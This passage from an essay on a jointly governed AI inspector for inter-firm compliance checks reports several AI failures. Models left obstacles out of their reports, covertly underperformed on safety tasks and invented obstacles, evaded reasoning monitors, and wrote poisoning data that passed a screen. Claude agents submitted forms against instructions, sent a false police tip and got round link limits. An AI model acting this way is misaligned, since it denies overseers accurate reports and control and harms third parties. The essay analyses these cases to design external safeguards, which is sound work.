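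### Faults in the inspector itself

A model can also mislead B without A's help. The previous sections relied on the inspector to answer "unsure" when records are missing, which requires it to report the problem. According to the OpenAI safety report that Mowshowitz quotes, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when they reported on their work.

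An inspector with this habit could fail to open the email thread about a dismissal, judge the case from the log alone, and answer "false". Neither firm should rely on the model to report such failures, because ordinary code can list every file the model requested but didn't receive. The code could then change the verdict to "unsure" if any of those files mattered to the question.

OpenAI has also disclosed related faults. The Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals more AI misadventures* describes six incidents that the company reported in September 2026, including models that hid their mistakes in summaries of their work and made up data. Another of Mowshowitz's essays, *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, quotes OpenAI's finding that the model did worse on coding tasks framed as safety research. It completed about 10% of the items on a hidden checklist, compared with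 about 16% on matched tasks presented as work on AI capabilities. The model also reported obstacles that did not exist. In most of these sessions, its written reasoning contained no obvious decision to do less, and OpenAI's monitors did not flag the behaviour.

Marcus Williams of OpenAI thinks the simplest explanation is that the model found the tasks dubious but didn't want to refuse openly. If so, the finding is relevant to A and B, because a model might also find it dubious to search the private emails of thousands of employees for evidence against their employer. An inspector that quietly made less effort would tend to answer "false" or "unsure". The planted records would reveal this only if the model treated them exactly like the real ones.

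Reading the model's written reasoning afterwards is not a complete safeguard either. OpenAI reports that models of the GPT-6 Astra class could evade monitors that read their reasoning, although the evidence comes mainly from tests in which researchers told them to try. A's private report contains the inspector's reasoning, which is useful evidence in a dispute but may leave out the real reason for a verdict.

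An inspector could also cheat by answering from the first few files it opened and claiming to have read the rest. The UK AI Security Institute counts a model as cheating when it goes outside the scope of its task or does something the rules explicitly prohibit. It looked for this in tests where nobody had told the models to cheat. Ordinary code could expose an inspector that skipped files by also recording which files it opened.

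Finally, A and B might want to know what the model learned from. Suppose the company that trained it published all of its training data, and both firms screened the data and found nothing objectionable. The model could still be misaligned. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (October 2026), Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic told Claude to write training data that would make a small research model misaligned but still pass a safety screen. Claude was allowed to practise against the screen and succeeded after enough attempts, mostly with fiction and role-play.

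It was a stress test on a small model, and Claude had as many tries as it needed, so it doesn't show that anyone has corrupted a widely used model in this way. But a government that wanted B to win its disputes could make the same effort. The fingerprint of the weights would still match, because both firms would be running the same corrupted model. Using inspectors from several companies in different countries protects better than screening the data, because the attacker would then have to corrupt most of them.

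## Who decides what the inspector may be asked, and who can change it?

Using models from several companies helps only if somebody chooses them fairly. B would like a model that is quick to find fault, and A would like a lenient one. Most other settings in the inspection raise the same problem, which flow governance addresses. Under Trask and colleagues' definition, everyone with standing (a legitimate stake in how people use the information) needs a guarantee that the flow will keep to its intended use.

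### Six decisions

A and B must agree on who holds each of six powers. The last column of the table gives one workable set of rules, in which A, B and a neutral person or firm each hold one of three keys.

| Decision | Risk if A decides alone | Risk if B decides alone | Possible rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording of questions | A approves only harmless ones | B fishes for A's clients | Any two of the three holders, within the agreed scope |
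| Choice and replacement of the model | A picks one it knows how to mislead | B picks one it has secretly trained | Both firms, and only between inspections |
| Types of record in scope | A leaves out its AI agents' logs | B adds A's board papers | Both firms |
| Keys to the records | A withholds them | B reads everything | A releases them only to an enclave running the signed plan |
| Time of deletion | A destroys evidence before anyone questions a verdict | B keeps A's records forever | The enclave's copy goes at once, and A keeps the originals for an agreed period |
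| Power to stop | A stops when the inspector gets close | B stops before a verdict clears A | Either firm can pause, but only two holders can cancel |

The enclave can delete its copy immediately because B already has the hourly fingerprints. If A appeals a month later, A can reload the records and B can check them against the fingerprints. A must be required to keep the originals, though, or B could not reopen a doubtful verdict.

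The power to stop the inspection is harder to divide. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues on how states could check each other's compliance with AI agreements, considers a data centre that two rival states guard together. It suggests that each state might reserve the right to wipe or destroy every device with a memory, in case the other attacks the building. In an inspection, wiping the machine would do A and B very little harm, since A still has its records and the inspection can start again. But a firm that wiped the machine every time the inspector reached question 17 would in effect cancel the inspection, so the agreement needs a limit on restarts.

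### Signatures and split keys

Both firms sign the plan described earlier. Before it runs anything, the program in the enclave checks the signatures and rejects any question that lacks the required ones. B can't secretly install a program that skips this check, because A releases the keys to its records only after attestation shows that the agreed program is running.

Encryption keys can also limit which records the inspector can read. A can encrypt each type of record under a different key and release only the keys for emails, tickets, approval logs and agent logs. The inspector then can't read the board papers, even if a badly worded question or a planted email directs it to them.

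The firms can split a key among three holders so that any two of them are needed to recover it. One method hides the key as the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis. If the key is 7 and the line rises by 3 with each step, its heights at steps 1, 2 and 3 are 10, 13 and 16, and each holder gets one of these numbers. Any two holders can work out the line and recover the key. One holder alone learns nothing about it, because a line through a single point can cross the axis anywhere. Real systems do similar arithmetic with very large numbers.

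Each holder can approve questions with its own signing key while the program counts valid signatures, so approval doesn't require a split key. This also leaves a record of who approved what. A split key is more useful for stored material such as A's private report, which only A can read in the designs described so far. If the enclave instead encrypted the report under a split key, B and the neutral holder could unlock it together in the neutral holder's office, and only the neutral holder would read it, looking for signs of planted text. A would have to trust the neutral holder not to pass the contents to B.

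Requiring all three holders to agree would protect A better but would be fragile. Harack and colleagues discuss this problem for licences that AI chips would need in order to run. If every holder must agree, each has a veto, and losing one key blocks all future licences. If each of the three holders is independently unavailable 5% of the time, a rule that needs all three works about 86% of the time, and a rule that needs any two works about 99%.

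The weakness of the two-of-three rule is that B and the neutral holder can outvote A on everything it covers. In the table, the rule therefore covers the wording of questions but not the model or the types of record.

### Settling a disputed question

Suppose the inspector has found that a person approved every large loan. B suspects that A's managers sign whatever the software proposes, so it drafts a new question: "Did an AI system set the interest rate on any large loan?" A objects because the agreement requires a person to decide whether to lend, but not to set the rate, and because the answer would tell B something about how A sets its prices.

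1. B signs the question and sends it to A and the neutral holder. It has only one signature, so the enclave won't run it.
2. A has three working days to sign it or object in writing.
3. The neutral holder, perhaps a retired judge, reads the question, the agreement and both firms' arguments, but none of A's records.
4. The judge agrees with A that prices are outside the agreement, but thinks B's worry is legitimate, and suggests "Did any large loan go out on terms that no person had approved?"
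5. B and the judge sign the new wording. The program finds two valid signatures and runs the question over A's objection. It uses up one of B's 40 questions.

The signatures cover the exact text, so nobody can change a word after the judge approves it. A could still refuse to release the keys to its records, which should count as a failed inspection, like a missing signature.

Asking also has a downside for B, because A learns from the dispute what B suspects and can be more careful in the next quarter.

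To help keep the judge independent, the firms could split the fee equally, appoint the judge for a fixed term, and require both firms' signatures to replace the judge. If they couldn't agree on a replacement, an arbitration body could choose one, as such bodies already do in commercial disputes.

### Trials of joint approval

In 2024, OpenMined tested joint approval with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) describes how an evaluator could test a company's secret model on secret questions. Each organisation put its asset on its own server, along with a mock version. A researcher wrote the test code using only the mock versions and submitted it with rules for its inputs, its outputs and the conditions for running it. Both organisations reviewed and signed the code. An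 enclave in Microsoft's cloud then ran it, sent the results to the researcher and shut down.

The trial tested the approval process, but no one risked exposing real secrets. The "secret" model was GPT-2, a small model that OpenAI had published years earlier, and the "secret" questions were five rows from a public biology dataset. Harack therefore overstates what happened by saying the code ran against private data.

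The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. The computers needed 1 minute and 11 seconds, and people spent the other 96% of the time writing and approving the computation. At that rate, approving 40 questions would take A and B about 18 hours a quarter, which is manageable. But the participants were cooperating on a single call, so 18 hours is probably close to the minimum.

Some participants found the technical detail heavy and wanted something as simple as a web browser's lock icon. That would be fine for a customer, but A's engineers need to see the details an icon hides. The trial also let the researcher import outside software packages without restriction. If A and B allowed this, their reviewers would have to read those packages too. It would be easier to agree once on a standard template, so that each new question changed only a sentence or two. NIST is working with OpenMined on evaluations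 that protect both sides' data and plans to use the results in voluntary standards, which might eventually supply such templates.

A trial with real secrets followed in August 2026, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. Two evaluators, the nonprofit AVERI and Singapore's AI safety institute, tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on unpublished questions. Google couldn't see the questions or the answers, and the evaluators couldn't see the model's weights. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, explain that hiding the questions stops a company from training its model on the test. The enclaves ran in Google's cloud, so the evaluators depended on the hardware to keep Google out of them, as B would if A hosted the inspector.

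*Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) describes an earlier OpenMined project that let outside researchers study how the video site Dailymotion recommends videos. The researchers developed their code on mock data and proposed a topic to the company. A could likewise give B a thousand invented records in the formats A's real systems use.

The organisations in all three projects wanted to take part, so the projects are good evidence that joint approval is practical, but not that it would survive a serious dispute.

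### What a model can contribute

A model could do much of the preparation. B's lawyer could describe a worry in plain language, and the model could draft the question and its code. It could also try several wordings on the invented records. The answer to B's question about interest rates might be "true" for any lender that uses pricing software, and B would then see that the question was poor before anyone argued about it.

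A model can also compare a proposed question with the agreed scope, as in the VALID or INVALID check in Rinberg's design. This would quickly catch obviously improper questions, such as one about A's launch dates. But B could keep rewording an improper question until the model accepted it, so a VALID result shouldn't replace the signatures.

The judge is a better choice than a model to hold the third key, although a model would answer in seconds, cost almost nothing, and B could not hire it away. Either firm could rehearse its arguments on its own copy of an open model, just as A could rehearse planted text. Neither firm could sue the model for a bad ruling, and the model would face no penalty for making one. A and B would also be giving an AI system the final say over an agreement meant to keep certain decisions with people. A model could reasonably advise the judge, or settle minor disputes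 if either firm could appeal to the judge.

The model, however, has no standing to amend the agreement. If A and B decide next year that hiring should also be a reserved decision, a model can draft the clause, but only the two firms can adopt it.

A's employees and customers also have standing, at least under Trask and colleagues' definition, because the inspector reads their emails and loan files. But they don't sign anything in this arrangement. Harack and colleagues suggest that a national regulator could build a "neutral" inspection site and let industry and civil society groups check it on behalf of the people they represent. On a smaller scale, A and B could show every signed question to a staff representative, who could pause any question that named an individual.

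### Why the limits must be outside the model

Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that on 9 October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. Anthropic describes most of the behaviour as persistence, in which Claude couldn't finish a task as given and worked around a restriction instead of stopping. The company considers the real-world impact minimal, but three of the cases are relevant to an inspector.

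A tester told Claude Haiku 4.5 to stop before the final submission of an online form. The model submitted the form several times because it expected another confirmation page. The instruction was clear, but nothing in the software enforced it.

In another test, Haiku's instructions prohibited steps such as logging in or sharing personal information, but didn't mention submitting forms. It sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder. People who list forbidden actions will usually forget something, so A and B should list the few actions the inspector may take and block the rest.

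In the third case, a limit outside the model failed. Anthropic limits the length of the web addresses that some of its tools will open, partly to block injection attacks. Several models got around this limit with free link-shortening services. An outside limit therefore has to cover every way around it. If A and B capped the size of each file the inspector could send out, for example, the inspector could still send many small ones.

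Anthropic responded by cutting off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it could show that its safeguards were reliable. The company acknowledges that alignment training alone may not be enough, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes one of the outside controls, a separate classifier that monitors for attempts to escape a test environment. When the classifier detects an attempt, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. In Anthropic's tests, its newer safeguards blocked every reported case, but the company already knew about those cases.

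Many of the incidents began with unclear or impossible tasks, and an inspector will get many of these. Suppose the answer to a question about a dismissal is in a manager's private notes, which are out of scope. A persistent inspector might find a password in an email and try to log in to the manager's account. If the enclave has no outside connection and no key to the notes, the attempt fails regardless of the model's intent. The "unsure" verdict also helps because it gives the inspector a legitimate way to finish an impossible task.

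Somebody also has to read the logs. Haiku sent the false tip on 18 July, and Anthropic found it more than ten weeks later, on 28 September. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* that, after the October disclosure, US officials said they were now requiring AI companies to notify affected parties. A and B could build a similar rule into the program by having it alert all three key holders whenever it blocks an action.

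### Watching the people behind the inspector

The inspector's lack of memory removes one part of the recursive oversight problem. But the inspection still depends on the company that trained the model, the company that certifies the chip, whoever runs the service that checks the attestations, and the engineers who review the code. The neutral holder can also decide the outcome of any vote on a question.

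The model's maker may compete with the inspected party. If A sold lending software, the best available model might come from a company with a rival product. The problem would be much worse if A were an AI developer, because nearly every capable model would come from a competitor and B would not accept A's own.

Trask and colleagues argue that the barriers to structured transparency "are less fundamental than they often appear", and that cryptographic tools can in theory process data without a trusted third party seeing it. Harack and colleagues are more cautious. They hope that rivals may be able to answer the question of who watches the watchers by checking each other's code and data.

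There are also good reasons to think that the need for trust has only moved, not disappeared. According to the account of the 2024 trial, anyone could run the attestation service, but the participants would need to trust whoever did. Harack and colleagues describe a regress in checking the tests. One state might use a secret test to find a weakness in another's military AI, such as a failure to recognise a particular camouflage pattern. So someone has to check the test, and then someone has to check that check. They don't claim to have solved the problem, but they suggest partial remedies, such as giving assessors from neutral states more access, or making the party that wrote a test commit to it before learning which checks it will face.

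Moving the trust still helps protect A's privacy. A bribed human auditor could hand over everything, whereas a bribed attestation service has nothing to hand over unless somebody also breaks into the machine. If each of these two failures had a 5% chance and they were independent, both would happen 0.25% of the time. They may not be independent, since a government that can pressure the chip maker may be able to pressure the cloud company too. And a flaw in a popular chip could expose every inspection that uses it, while a dishonest auditor exposes only their own clients.

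The gain is smaller for the verdicts, because whoever trained the model still influences every answer.

In practice, the regress mostly ends with A and B. Each has a strong motive to catch the other and can read the code, check the signatures and leave the agreement, but neither can do much about the weights or the inside of the chip.

### Who inspected whom in arms control

States have chosen inspectors for decades. The Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University keeps a database of arms control agreements, with 99 verified compliance mechanisms from 1959 to 2015. Two teams analysed it during a research sprint in April 2026. Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues (2026) count 31 agreements in *Who Watches?*, and the other team counts 33, but their percentages match.

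| Who inspects | Agreements between two states (61 mechanisms) | Agreements among more states (38 mechanisms) |
|---|---|---|
| The parties themselves | 58 (95%) | 20 (53%) |
| An institution | 3 (5%) | 18 (47%) |

*How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) gives an example of two states inspecting each other. For 13 years, thirty American inspectors lived beside a missile factory in the Russian town of Votkinsk and watched every truck that left. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah.

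Andersson Sundén and colleagues attribute the pattern partly to coordination, since two parties can inspect each other but hundreds can't. A neutral body's findings are also harder to dismiss as political. The same would be true of lenders. A and B are one pair, but 50 lenders would form 1,225 pairs, so a common institution would be far simpler.

Institutions also carried out 9 of the 13 challenge inspections in the data, in which one party demands a check because it suspects a violation. Because institutions account for only 21% of all mechanisms, Chennery and colleagues conclude that institutional credibility matters in hostile situations. That may be right, but the sample is small, and challenge inspections were concentrated in agreements among many states, where institutions are common anyway. The data also covers which arrangements states chose, not which ones worked.

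Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose an inspectorate for a future AI treaty, modelled partly on the body that enforces the ban on chemical weapons. It would continuously monitor electricity use, chip exports and cloud computing, and send inspectors to sites when something looked wrong. Unusual computing activity would trigger a challenge automatically, because states have tended not to accuse a violator that has a powerful ally.

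A and B could adopt the automatic trigger. If more than an agreed share of the loans in the bank's records were missing from A's, the program could run a follow-up question that both firms had signed in advance. B wouldn't have to accuse anyone, which would help if B also did business with A.

Staffing the inspectorate would be difficult. Inspectors at the international nuclear and chemical weapons agencies earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. AI inspectors could take over much of the reading, but the inspectorate would still need people who could judge how well they worked. AI changes every 6 to 24 months, so inspection procedures would need constant revision. Some revisions would have to be made without a new treaty, which would give the inspectorate's staff a power to change the procedures that A and B had kept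 for themselves.

Chennery and colleagues would start with individual governments overseeing individual AI companies and build an international inspectorate later. Harack and colleagues take no position on whether an international body is desirable, though they think institutions are most useful when three or more states have to cooperate.

Harack and colleagues describe in detail how people could step in when an automated check can't settle a dispute. A human assessor would work in a neutral data centre guarded by both sides, see only the data the inspected state had agreed to show, and report one bit per judgement. The assessor might then be barred for some years from working for any state or major AI company. In the most extreme version, the assessor would live in isolation for years, which they consider unworkable in most cases. For A and B, a confidentiality contract and a two-year ban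 on working for either firm would probably be enough.

### Companies with a shared court, and states without one

If A and B are in the same country, a court can order A to open its private report, award damages, replace a corrupt neutral holder and question engineers under oath. The technical tools then only have to make cheating visible, since the court can deal with it. The third key could go to a regulator, although A might worry that the regulator would use what it learned for other purposes. The firms would also need advice on competition law, since rival lenders who exchange information can attract suspicion. A list of signed questions would help them show that they did not exchange prices.

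Rival states have no court above them. Harack and colleagues note that a state can always seize a site on its own territory by force, so any scheme has to allow for this. Two-out-of-three voting is also much weaker between states, because a state that lost a vote over a question about its military secrets would probably leave the agreement instead of answering. States are therefore likely to insist on a veto over every question, and would have to accept that some inspections end in deadlock.

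Without a court, the main penalty for a violation is that the other side stops complying too. Harack and colleagues suggest giving states more to lose by leaving. States could gradually move some of their AI computing into neutral data centres, in step, and a state that left would lose access to its share. They also suggest spreading the centres across several countries, so that no host could extract concessions by threatening to shut one down.

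Private lenders in rival countries are an intermediate case. If A is Chinese and B is American, they can agree to arbitration, and courts in both countries generally enforce foreign arbitration awards. But either government could forbid its own firm to release the records, and the neutral holder's signature could not override that.
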